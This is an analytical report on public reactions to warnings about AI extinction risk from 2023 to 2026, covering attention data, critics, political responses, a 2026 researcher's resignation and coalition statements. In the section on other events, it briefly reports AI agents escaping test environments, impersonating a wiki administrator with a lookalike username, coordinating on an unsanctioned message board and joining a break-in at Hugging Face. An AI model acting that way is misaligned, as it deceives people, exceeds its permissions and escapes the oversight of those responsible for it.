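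Google searches for most of these subjects rose after the warnings. Compared with the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings, searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations, AI ethics by 1.0, and algorithmic bias by 0.5. Searches for Bender hardly changed, and searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5 standard deviations. Several well-known critics, including Bender and Narayanan, gained Twitter followers faster during or just after the burst of attention to extinction risk.

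Their organizations also kept raising money. The table shows grants from the Ford Foundation to two of the best-known groups.

| Recipient | 2021 grant | August 2023 grant | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years | $0.11 million to $0.44 million |
| DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years | $1.10 million over 2 years | $0.33 million to $0.55 million |

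In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms from AI. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings.

Government policy was more mixed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had argued that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". At the Bletchley Park summit in November, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The British organizers said existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation. Critics could reasonably reply that leaving those issues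 to other processes is how existential risk crowds them out.

None of these figures settles whether warnings about extinction drew attention away from immediate harms, because interest in AI of every kind was growing. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about AI in one month, 40 of them on immediate harms, and 200 in the same month a year later, 60 of them on immediate harms. Coverage of immediate harms has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 40% to 30%. Whether the warnings reduced that coverage depends on how many articles on immediate harms editors would have run without them. The data make a collapse in attention to immediate harms very unlikely, but that attention may have grown faster without the warnings.

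### A title that predicts everyone's death

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was published on 16 September 2025. It entered the New York Times bestseller list, which indicates strong early sales but not necessarily a large total, because the list ranks books without giving sales figures.

Reviewers of the book disagreed sharply. David Shariatmadari of *The Guardian* took its argument seriously and praised its clarity, while Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* found it superficially appealing but fatally flawed. In *The Atlantic*, the science writer Adam Becker argued that predictions of doom help the industry by making its products seem more powerful than they are, much as *Nature* had argued two years earlier. The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes existential risk from AI seriously, thought the book far too confident.

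Part of the dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) was about its title. Soares and Yudkowsky say in the introduction that they don't mean it as hyperbole, but they limit the claim there to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. A critic who responds only to the title may therefore be attacking a stronger claim than the book makes. The difference is small, though, because Soares and Yudkowsky see little prospect of better techniques arriving in time.

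The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts what will happen if someone builds superintelligent AI, not that anyone will. Some people misread it as fatalism. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building it, through an international treaty enforced by military strikes if necessary.

By the end of 2025 no government had adopted such a treaty. The book's title can't be blamed for that, because a worldwide halt would have been extremely hard to negotiate whatever the book was called. The mixed reviews probably don't amount to a backlash either. Any book with a bold thesis gets some hostile reviews, and many of the objections here were to the argument. An earlier survey showed that a Harvard audience became more worried after hearing the case debated.

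### The creature and the charge of regulatory capture

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* in his newsletter on 13 October 2025. He compared people who work on AI to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and sees only clothes on a chair, but Clark wrote that people who turn on the light with AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said he was both optimistic about the technology and afraid of it, and wanted companies to be more open about what they observe.

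The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for example by supporting rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

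The charge was more than two years old and had first been popular with critics on the left. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* made it in 2023, after Altman suggested that the government license companies to train powerful models. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, called licenses "kinda a moat", meaning a defense against competitors. Republicans such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance later made similar arguments.

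Clark called the attack perplexing. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at greater length. He stressed how much the company agreed with the administration and pointed out that the California law it had supported, SB 53, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. The exemption is a good answer to the claim that the law was designed to crush startups. Anthropic could still have supported the law out of self-interest, because a company that already publishes safety plans loses little when its large rivals have to do the same.

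In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Clark's metaphor probably had little to do with it. Months earlier, Republicans in Congress had tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Anthropic had opposed the ban. California's governor signed SB 53 two weeks before the essay appeared. Sacks's post was about the company's strategy and the state laws, not whether AI resembles a creature. The essay prompted his post, but a dry policy memo might have done so too.

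Sacks spoke for a Republican White House, whereas Bender and *Nature* did not represent a political party in the 2023 episodes. This difference matters for polarization because his accusation signaled to Republicans which side to take, though few voters probably noticed an argument between two technologists on X.

### Whether extinction language invites violence

Some critics make the more serious charge that telling people everyone will die encourages attacks on the people building AI. They reason that most people accept violence in defense of many lives, so a person who believes an executive is about to kill eight billion people might conclude that almost anything is justified.

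In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after police received a report that a man was threatening to harm people there. The man had helped found Stop AI, a protest group that uses civil disobedience to try to block AI development. The group said he had assaulted another member and abandoned its commitment to nonviolence, and that it had warned the police and AI companies about him.

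A more serious attack came on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. It burned a gate and hurt nobody. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old from Texas. They say he then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, and that he carried a document that warned of humanity's extinction by AI and called for killing AI executives. If so, he explained his actions at least partly by fear of extinction. His lawyer said he was having a mental health crisis.

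PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had posted in its public chat group but had no role in the organization. Altman wrote that night that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", but he was thinking of a critical magazine article about himself, not of warnings about extinction.

Yudkowsky had answered the charge three years earlier, in a note to the TIME article. He accepted that laws and treaties ultimately depend on force, and said writers should be honest about it. But he distinguished lawful force, such as a state enforcing a treaty, from an individual deciding to shoot an official. He added that calling a treaty "violence" could itself encourage terrorism, because it blurs this difference.

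The distinction is sound, and the article contains no call for individuals to attack anyone. A desperate reader might still accept the prediction and reject the distinction, especially if he believes governments will do nothing. Yudkowsky made that belief easier to hold by writing that he expected everyone to die and did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. But he gave no reason to think a firebomb would help. Many companies in several countries are building AI, so an attack on one executive would leave the other companies working, probably with more public sympathy.

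Violence has also accompanied fears about AI other than extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note that read "No data centers". If the attack on Altman's house discredits warnings about extinction, then the Indianapolis shooting should also discredit local campaigns about data centers' use of electricity and water, which few people would accept.

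Researchers also can't tell from two or three incidents how much a kind of language raises the risk of violence. Millions of people have read that AI might kill everyone, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. Researchers would need to know how many attacks would have happened if experts had expressed the same fear in calmer words, or if the suspects had found another cause. The incidents still give campaigners a practical reason to say plainly and often that violence is wrong and would fail.

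### The problem with famous cases

People remember these episodes because a backlash followed, which makes them a poor sample for judging whether vivid language causes backlash. The quantity of interest is:

P(backlash | vivid warning) − P(backlash | plain warning)

A collection of famous backlashes shows how many of them followed vivid warnings, but not whether vivid language makes backlash more likely. Suppose experts issue 80 prominent warnings in vivid language and 20 in plain language, and a quarter of each kind meets organized opposition. Vivid warnings would then account for 20 of the 25 backlashes, or 80%, even though vivid language made no difference.

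Evidence is lacking on warnings that drew little opposition. In 2015, thousands of people, including Musk and Stephen Hawking, signed a Future of Life Institute open letter on making AI safe and beneficial. It caused far less controversy than the 2023 letter. Its calmer tone may partly explain this, but it also asked for research rather than a pause, and the industry had much less money at stake.

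Comparisons among the four episodes face the same difficulty, because the words, the speaker and the policy all differed from one to the next. Yudkowsky's article had the most alarming language and the most drastic proposal. The extinction statement was the plainest of the four texts and proposed no policy, yet *Nature* still told people to stop talking about doomsday. To separate these influences, a researcher could collect every prominent open letter and essay on AI risk since 2015, have people rate the language without knowing how each text was received, and compare the reactions to texts that asked for similar policies.

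## The September 2026 resignation warning and the response to it

The reaction to a September 2026 resignation is easier to measure than earlier reactions because much of it took place on one website within a few weeks.

### From the resignation to the White House

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had quit Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, also reports that he predicted superhuman systems that could break into any computer, "revolutionize any field overnight" and gain real power.

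The shoggoth and the parrot are metaphors for AI itself, whereas "gambling" is a metaphor for what AI companies do. It implies that the companies are choosing to risk other people's lives in the hope of gain. In Entman's terms, the phrase contains a cause and a moral judgment, both of which the 2023 extinction statement left out.

The gambling metaphor also leaves out part of Coxon's argument. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, not fake. In Coxon's account, researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Calling this gambling suggests that they feel freer to stop than they do.

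Some of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Like other p(doom) figures, his estimate changed in meaning as people repeated it. A blog post from 13 September, *I Agree With Jacob* by paddo (2026), gives it as over 10% "this decade", which makes the deadline about six years earlier.

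Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed developing ways to "pace" the most advanced AI, so that models don't get out of control once AI begins to develop itself. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had backed the same idea in July.

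The blogger paddo concluded that if the chief executive, Amodei, agrees with the whistleblower, Coxon, they were never disagreeing about the facts. That goes slightly too far, because a 10% chance of extinction is a forecast, and Amodei said he disagreed with Coxon about something. But Coxon and Hubinger clearly held similar views of the danger. They differed over what someone with those views should do, and Coxon left while Hubinger stayed.

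Politicians reacted within days. On 9 September Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On 14 September President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Around the same time, the White House shared a post in which a Pentagon account called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about existential risk from AI.

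Trump's tone then softened, though he moved much further on the danger of AI than on regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reported that he announced an AI task force on 4 October. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

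### How much attention the warning drew

Three reports give view counts for Coxon's thread.

| Date | Approximate total |
|---|---|
| 9 September | more than 100 million |
| 13 September | 169 million |
| 25 September | 173 million |

The thread gained about 34 million views a day over its first five days and about a third of a million a day over the next twelve, a roughly hundredfold drop. Huamani writes that it reached more than 100 million "people" overnight, but the number of people was probably lower because one person can account for several views.

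According to paddo, the total was 28 times that of Jan Leike's posts about leaving OpenAI, which implies about 6 million views for Leike. Leike had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI and was far better known than Coxon, so seniority doesn't explain the difference. Coxon's harsher wording might explain it, but so might the timing, because Leike resigned in 2024, when AI systems were much weaker and no company had announced that its models had broken out of a test.

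Journalists covering the thread focused on Coxon himself. He had a Wikipedia article within a day. On 10 September, in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, Pearl (2026) described him as an overnight sensation. A week later the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal published a profile, *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Much of the public probably learned of the warning from coverage like this rather than from X.

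Blue Rose Research, the firm that tests videos for Democrats, produced the best-known estimate of how much more important AI became to people as an issue, which view counts don't measure. David Shor of Blue Rose posted the estimate on X. According to Johnston's one-sentence summary, the salience of AI rose more in a week than it had in the past year. Johnston gives no question wording, sample size or margin of error.

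Without those details, the estimate could describe a large change or a small one. Suppose a firm scores the importance of each issue from 0 to 100. The claim would be true if AI rose from 20 to 22 over a year and then to 25 in a week, but also if it rose from 20 to 20.5 and then to 21.1, which hardly anyone would notice. The larger change is more plausible, given how fast AI was already rising in Blue Rose's March ranking. But it was rising from 30th place, so even after a large rise it could still have mattered less to voters in September than prices or health care.

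Blue Rose's issue rankings have used MaxDiff, which makes people choose between issues. If the September estimate did too, it shows that people chose AI over other issues more often, which could mean they cared more about AI or less about something else.

It is unknown whether the rise lasted, because the estimate covers a single week. The later polls don't show whether it did, because they measured fear of AI or support for regulation, and people can stay worried about AI for months after their attention returns to everyday concerns such as rent.

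Johnston also describes a "preference cascade", in which people who privately hold an opinion begin to express it once they see others do so. If that is right, the thread may have changed what people were willing to say more than what they believed. The July endorsement by more than 1,000 employees supports this reading for the AI companies, since many insiders had accepted the idea of pacing before Coxon resigned. It is weak evidence about the wider public, who had less reason to keep quiet.

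### Ten thousand hostile posts

Johnston's main subject was the backlash. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts that had attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary, and criticizing METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All nine predated Coxon's resignation, and Johnston found that each one spiked immediately after it.

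These categories mix disagreement about policy (issue polarization) with dislike of the people on the other side (affective polarization). Arguing that courts can already deal with harm from AI is an example of the first, and calling a movement a cult is an example of the second. Counting them together shows how much criticism there was, but not how hostile it was.

According to Johnston, much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working on the industry's behalf. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and people connected to the *All-In* podcast. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, and by a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

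He chose every account because it had attacked AI safety advocates, so the analysis can't show how common such attacks were on X or whether supportive posts outnumbered them. This selection may also have exaggerated the spike, since accounts picked because they posted attacks in September will look unusually active that month.

It is also hard to say how much of the backlash came from industry, because the answer depends on whether one counts people or posts. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who attack AI safety advocates, 30 work for industry groups and post 100 times each, while the other 970 post twice each. Industry staff would make up 3% of the attackers but write 61% of the posts. A researcher who looked only at the most active accounts might find only industry staff.

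The simultaneous spike is weak evidence of coordination. The relevant Bayes factor is:

P(spike | coordinated campaign) / P(spike | separate reactions)

A coordinated campaign would almost certainly produce a spike, say with a probability of 0.95. But people who dislike AI safety advocates would also be very likely to produce one by responding separately to a thread with more than 100 million views, say with a probability of 0.90. The spike is then only 1.06 times as likely with a campaign as without one, so it should barely change anyone's mind about whether there was a campaign. Identical wording from unconnected accounts, shared instructions or records of payment would be much better evidence.

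Two months later, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) reported that over 80 influencers on X had probably received money to promote mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor, but one was labeled as an ad and named an industry-backed political group. These campaigns had run for more than a year, and some concerned chip exports rather than safety. They make paid attacks in September more plausible but don't show that anyone paid for the reaction to Coxon.

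Johnston also has a stake in the dispute. He works at The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies and publishes Model Republic, where his analysis appeared. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes his earlier investigation of a supposed reporter who had emailed loaded questions to an AI policy advocate. He found that AI had probably written the email. That experience is relevant, but he was also likely to look harder for industry influence than for influence on his own side. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and that they deserve skepticism too.

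### Whether Coxon had help

Critics made a similar accusation against Coxon. On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires, citing "familiar sources", posted on X that the public relations firm DEY. had been booking his interviews, although he had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organization. One source said DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to coincide with Coxon going public. A user of the conservative forum Free Republic reposted the claim the next day (SmokingJoe, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, 2026).

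Coxon might well have accepted a publicist's help after suddenly receiving hundreds of interview requests, even if he had truthfully said earlier that he had no publicist. The more serious allegation is that Soares was booked in advance, which would mean that someone outside Anthropic knew when Coxon was going to resign and planned around it. Pirate Wires attributes that allegation to one unnamed person.

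The story was told with more certainty as it spread. Pirate Wires' post had cited sources, but Smith (2026), writing for the conservative site RedState, presented the story as proof in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*. "Receipts" is slang for documentary evidence.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had raised a broader suspicion nine days before Pirate Wires' post, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He says Coxon belonged to an organized ideological movement before he worked at either company, and went public with its help. But Goertzel also says that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. Coxon could be sincere even if he planned the publicity, as most campaigners do.

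If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, the resignation is weaker evidence of danger. A researcher who becomes frightened on the job has probably seen something alarming, but Coxon would have been frightened when he arrived and might have resigned whatever he saw. His past matters less for his specific claims about the companies, because Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

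### A sales pitch, a distraction or a cartel

Many skeptics, especially on the left, say that talk of extinction is a sales pitch. They argue that a product that might destroy humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, which appeals to investors. The timing of the September warning supported this suspicion, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon's posts also said that AI would soon "revolutionize any field overnight", which might persuade an investor to buy shares despite the warnings in the rest of the thread.

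Coxon wrote that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". He told Axios that he didn't stand to profit from a higher valuation of Anthropic because he had left before his shares vested. Goertzel says the vesting date was only two months away. If so, Coxon may have given up a great deal of money, which makes greed an unlikely motive.

His finances can't show whether the warning helped Anthropic. But extinction is a risky theme for an advertisement. Within a day, the warning had prompted a promise of a bill to ban the product, and shareholders would lose heavily if Congress passed it. The argument that such warnings are sales pitches is more convincing for vague predictions of enormous power than for Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan. It is also an argument about motives, and a company can have a selfish reason to say something true.

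In September, Moody (2026) extended the objection that such language is a distraction to the word "rogue", which journalists were using for AI agents that had escaped their test environments. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, he called the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures important issues. In one case, OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They impersonated an administrator by replacing one letter in his username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before disclosing it.

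A reader who pictures a rogue agent may blame the software and forget to ask why the company failed to contain it or tell anyone. That is a good objection to the word "rogue", though the agents did act without permission, which is part of what people mean by it. Moody rejected the image but did not reject the warning that came with it. In the same article, he reported that researchers were increasingly concerned and were calling for a slowdown.

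Critics on the right focused on who would gain power. The Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), which compares AI safety organizations to the experts who once advised social media companies on disinformation. It describes "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who want to oversee the most advanced technology. The word "blob" makes many separate organizations seem like one shapeless mass, much as the shoggoth does with the many characters a language model can play.

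The Foundation mostly cites associations as evidence. One safety researcher had been a fellow at a think tank that tracked disinformation and had once called for special censorship measures against Trump. METR's chief executive has supported open borders, and METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. None of this shows that METR's findings are wrong, and federal funding is weak evidence of hostility to Trump while he runs the government.

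The Foundation raises a fair question about who should check the evaluators, particularly since it describes METR as Anthropic's favorite. Anthropic partly answered this in October by giving METR staff more access to the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it couldn't veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The economic reasoning behind the suit is sound, because customers tend to pay more for a worse product when rivals agree to produce less. Good intentions don't make such an agreement legal.

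The subscribers still have to show that there was an agreement, and public praise for the same idea from several executives doesn't establish one. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety with each other. Companies that were secretly colluding would have little reason to ask for permission, though a company that hoped to form a legal cartel might. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

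If the warnings are a sales pitch, companies would keep issuing them without slowing AI development. If companies want a cartel, they would support limits that hurt smaller rivals more than themselves. Leaders who believe their own warnings would accept limits that cost their companies money, even when nobody else gains. The details of the rules that companies support are better evidence for distinguishing between these explanations than their statements are.

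### What else happened in those weeks

Coxon's thread appeared during a run of bad news about AI. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic announced break-outs by their models about a week apart that summer. The wiki incident became public a few days before the thread, and that week the United Nations' human rights chief called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. On 17 September, PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behavior.

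Any of these events could have made AI seem more important. The July break-in probably wasn't enough by itself, because most participants in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of it. Those groups were small, but this suggests that Coxon's thread helped inform people who had missed the summer's incidents. The incidents in turn made his warning easier to believe. If each increased the other's effect, it makes little sense to ask what share of the attention each produced.

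Daily polling would help date the change. A rise that began on 5 September would point to the wiki incident, while one that began on 9 September would point to the thread. A comparison of whole weeks cannot separate the two, and the week after the thread also included Trump's post.

The midterm elections on 3 November help explain the speed of the political reaction. Candidates were looking for issues, and industry-funded political groups already had the staff and money to respond. The elections are a poor explanation for the sudden jump in salience, because everyone had known the date for years. YouGov found that Britons, who had no midterms, also grew more worried that month.

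Party cues could have made the episode a partisan dispute whatever words Coxon had chosen. Sanders adopted the warning on the first day and Trump rejected it on the sixth, so people who followed politics soon knew which side each leader was on. But if the attacks on X rose immediately after the resignation, as Johnston reports, Trump's post didn't start them, though it may have spread them to voters who had never heard of METR or effective altruism.

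To separate the effect of the warning from the effect of Trump's post calling such fears a hoax, pollsters would have needed to interview the same Republicans before 8 September, between 9 and 13 September, and after the post. In the middle period, the warning had already reached a huge audience but Trump hadn't yet responded. Trump's change of tone allows another test. If Republicans take their view of AI from him, more of them should have accepted that AI is dangerous by late November, while their opposition to broad regulation should have stayed about the same.

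## Who signs together and who attacks whom

Attacks on X show who dislikes whom, while signature lists, jointly written papers and campaign donations show who is willing to work together. Some of the pairings are surprising. In March 2023 Guillaume Verdon, posting as "Beff Jezos", joked that people who fear AI were the real shoggoth. In November 2026 he signed a statement about AI along with the founder of PauseAI.

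### Three statements

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) describes them as a mix of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

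"Pacing the Frontier", which employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, is much milder. They asked Washington to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Willison, 2026). They wanted the means to slow AI down but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed too.

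*The MisAnthropic Statement* is the harshest of the three. The Center for AI Safety organized it in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned IPO. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They say "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and condemn its "reckless attempt to amass power".

| | October 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
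|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Plain | Mild | Harsh |
| Demand | Ban superintelligence until two conditions are met | Help develop tools for slowing AI | Reject Anthropic's bid for power |
| Named opponent | None | None | Anthropic |
| Signatures | 134,015 by 2026 | 1,324 by early August | Over 1,000 by 24 November |
| Unlikely allies | Bannon and Rice | Staff of rival companies | Verdon and PauseAI's founder |

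The number of signatures is a poor measure of breadth. The October statement has had more than a year to collect them, while the November one had about 430 after a day, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. A better measure is the chance that two signatories picked at random belong to different groups:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Here each p is one group's share of the list. On the first day, 47% of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" worked at Anthropic, 29% at OpenAI, 17% at Google and 5% at Meta. D is therefore about 0.66, so two random signatories had a 66% chance of working for different companies. But if the groups are "AI industry" and "everyone else", D is close to zero, because nearly all the signatories worked in the industry.

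The statement was meant for employees of AI companies, so that narrowness isn't evidence against mild wording, which may well have helped within that group. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Colleagues who found that image absurd could still sign, because the statement didn't include it.

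A broad coalition can also form around a sweeping demand. The October statement asked for a worldwide ban, yet it attracted people from both ends of American politics. Its two conditions probably helped, since someone who thinks safe superintelligence is ten years away and someone who thinks it's impossible can both accept them. Most signatories, such as actors and broadcasters, also wouldn't have to give up a product under the ban.

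The November list is the best evidence that a shared opponent can bring rivals together. Verdon wants faster AI development, and PauseAI wants to halt it. They could both sign because the statement criticizes Anthropic for racing to build self-improving AI, which PauseAI opposes, and for "self-serving regulation", which people who want less regulation oppose. The statement doesn't propose a policy, so the signers didn't have to choose between these complaints.

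Some people who signed the November statement already had a grievance. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July, Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign an open letter against restricting such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had never advocated banning them. Tyler Johnston signed the statement two months after he catalogued attacks on AI safety advocates by accounts that favor faster development.

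Opposition to Anthropic has also divided people who agree about the danger of AI but disagree over whether a company that shares their fears should be building it. Anthropic's employees were the largest group behind the July statement, and Amodei signed both that and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. By November 2026 the Center was leading a campaign against Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute backed the campaign in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

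Three lists can't show which of these influences matters most. The November statement used harsh wording, named an opponent and proposed no policy, so any of these might explain who signed. Organizers also choose whom to invite and whose names to display. Of the 92 people listed on the website on the first day, at least 15 came from groups that campaign on or research the dangers of AI, and about a dozen were mathematicians. Nobody published a list of those who refused. An organizer could learn far more by randomly assigning invitees different versions of a statement and comparing who agreed to sign each.

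### Researchers who rarely write together

People who study existential risk and people who study immediate harms tend to publish separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, using papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for keywords such as "reward hacking" (safety) and "algorithmic bias" (ethics), then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

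From these papers they built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two, linking any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of the links stay within safety or within ethics, and the other 16.9% cross between them. The share of links to others in the same field is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

These percentages are consistent with each other. For every link that crosses, they imply 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics, which gives:

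(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

The share of links that crossed fields was 16.9%, far below the roughly 49% expected if each person had kept the same number of links but chosen co-authors without regard to field.

It isn't clear how Roytburg and Miller decided who belongs to which field. They call people "pure" safety authors if their papers match only safety keywords, "pure" ethics authors if their papers match only ethics keywords, and "mixed" otherwise. By these definitions, 51% of the people in the network are mixed. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because the paper would count for both and make at least one of them mixed. Yet the study reports links between safety and ethics. Its figures fit a division of the network into just two groups, so the researchers may have assigned mixed authors to the field they wrote about more.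 They don't give the rule, and another rule could produce a quite different percentage.

Some of the separation is also automatic, because researchers get their labels from the same papers that link them. Even if there were no camps and every research team picked its subject by tossing a coin, two people who had written only with each other would always have the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they shuffled the labels at random. Shuffling removes the connection between labels and papers, so the comparison exaggerates how unusual the real network is.

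Their other measures show a smaller divide. A safety researcher could reach 16.9% of ethics researchers within five links (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. But an ethics researcher could reach only 15.0% of other ethics researchers. Within seven links, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics fields, which the researchers see as a sign that the connection is fragile. When the field labels were shuffled, the share was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people would exist without any divide between the two fields.

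Even a deep separation wouldn't show that insults or metaphors caused it. Roytburg and Miller point to separate conferences, funding and university departments. The two fields also use different methods. A researcher who probes the inside of a neural network has little reason to write with one who interviews people after an algorithm rejects their loan application, even if they are on good terms. The separation could also cause the insults, since it's easier to mock people you never work with.

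The study pools its links from 2020 to 2025, a period that began before either the parrot or the masked shoggoth appeared, so its pooled results can't show whether hostile language drove the fields apart. If it did, the share of links between them should have fallen after the public quarrels of 2023, and by more than it fell between other neighboring fields. Roytburg and Miller's data could show whether this happened.

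### Names for the other side

Some of those quarrels concerned people more than ideas, and they produced labels that are now more common than the arguments behind them.

"Doomer" predates the AI debate. In the 2000s, people online used it for those who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and around 2018 it became a meme about a gloomy young man in a black hat. No one person seems to have coined the AI sense. It was in use by March 2023, when Verdon used it in a joke about the shoggoth, and the term "p(doom)" made it an easy name for anyone who gave a high probability of catastrophe.

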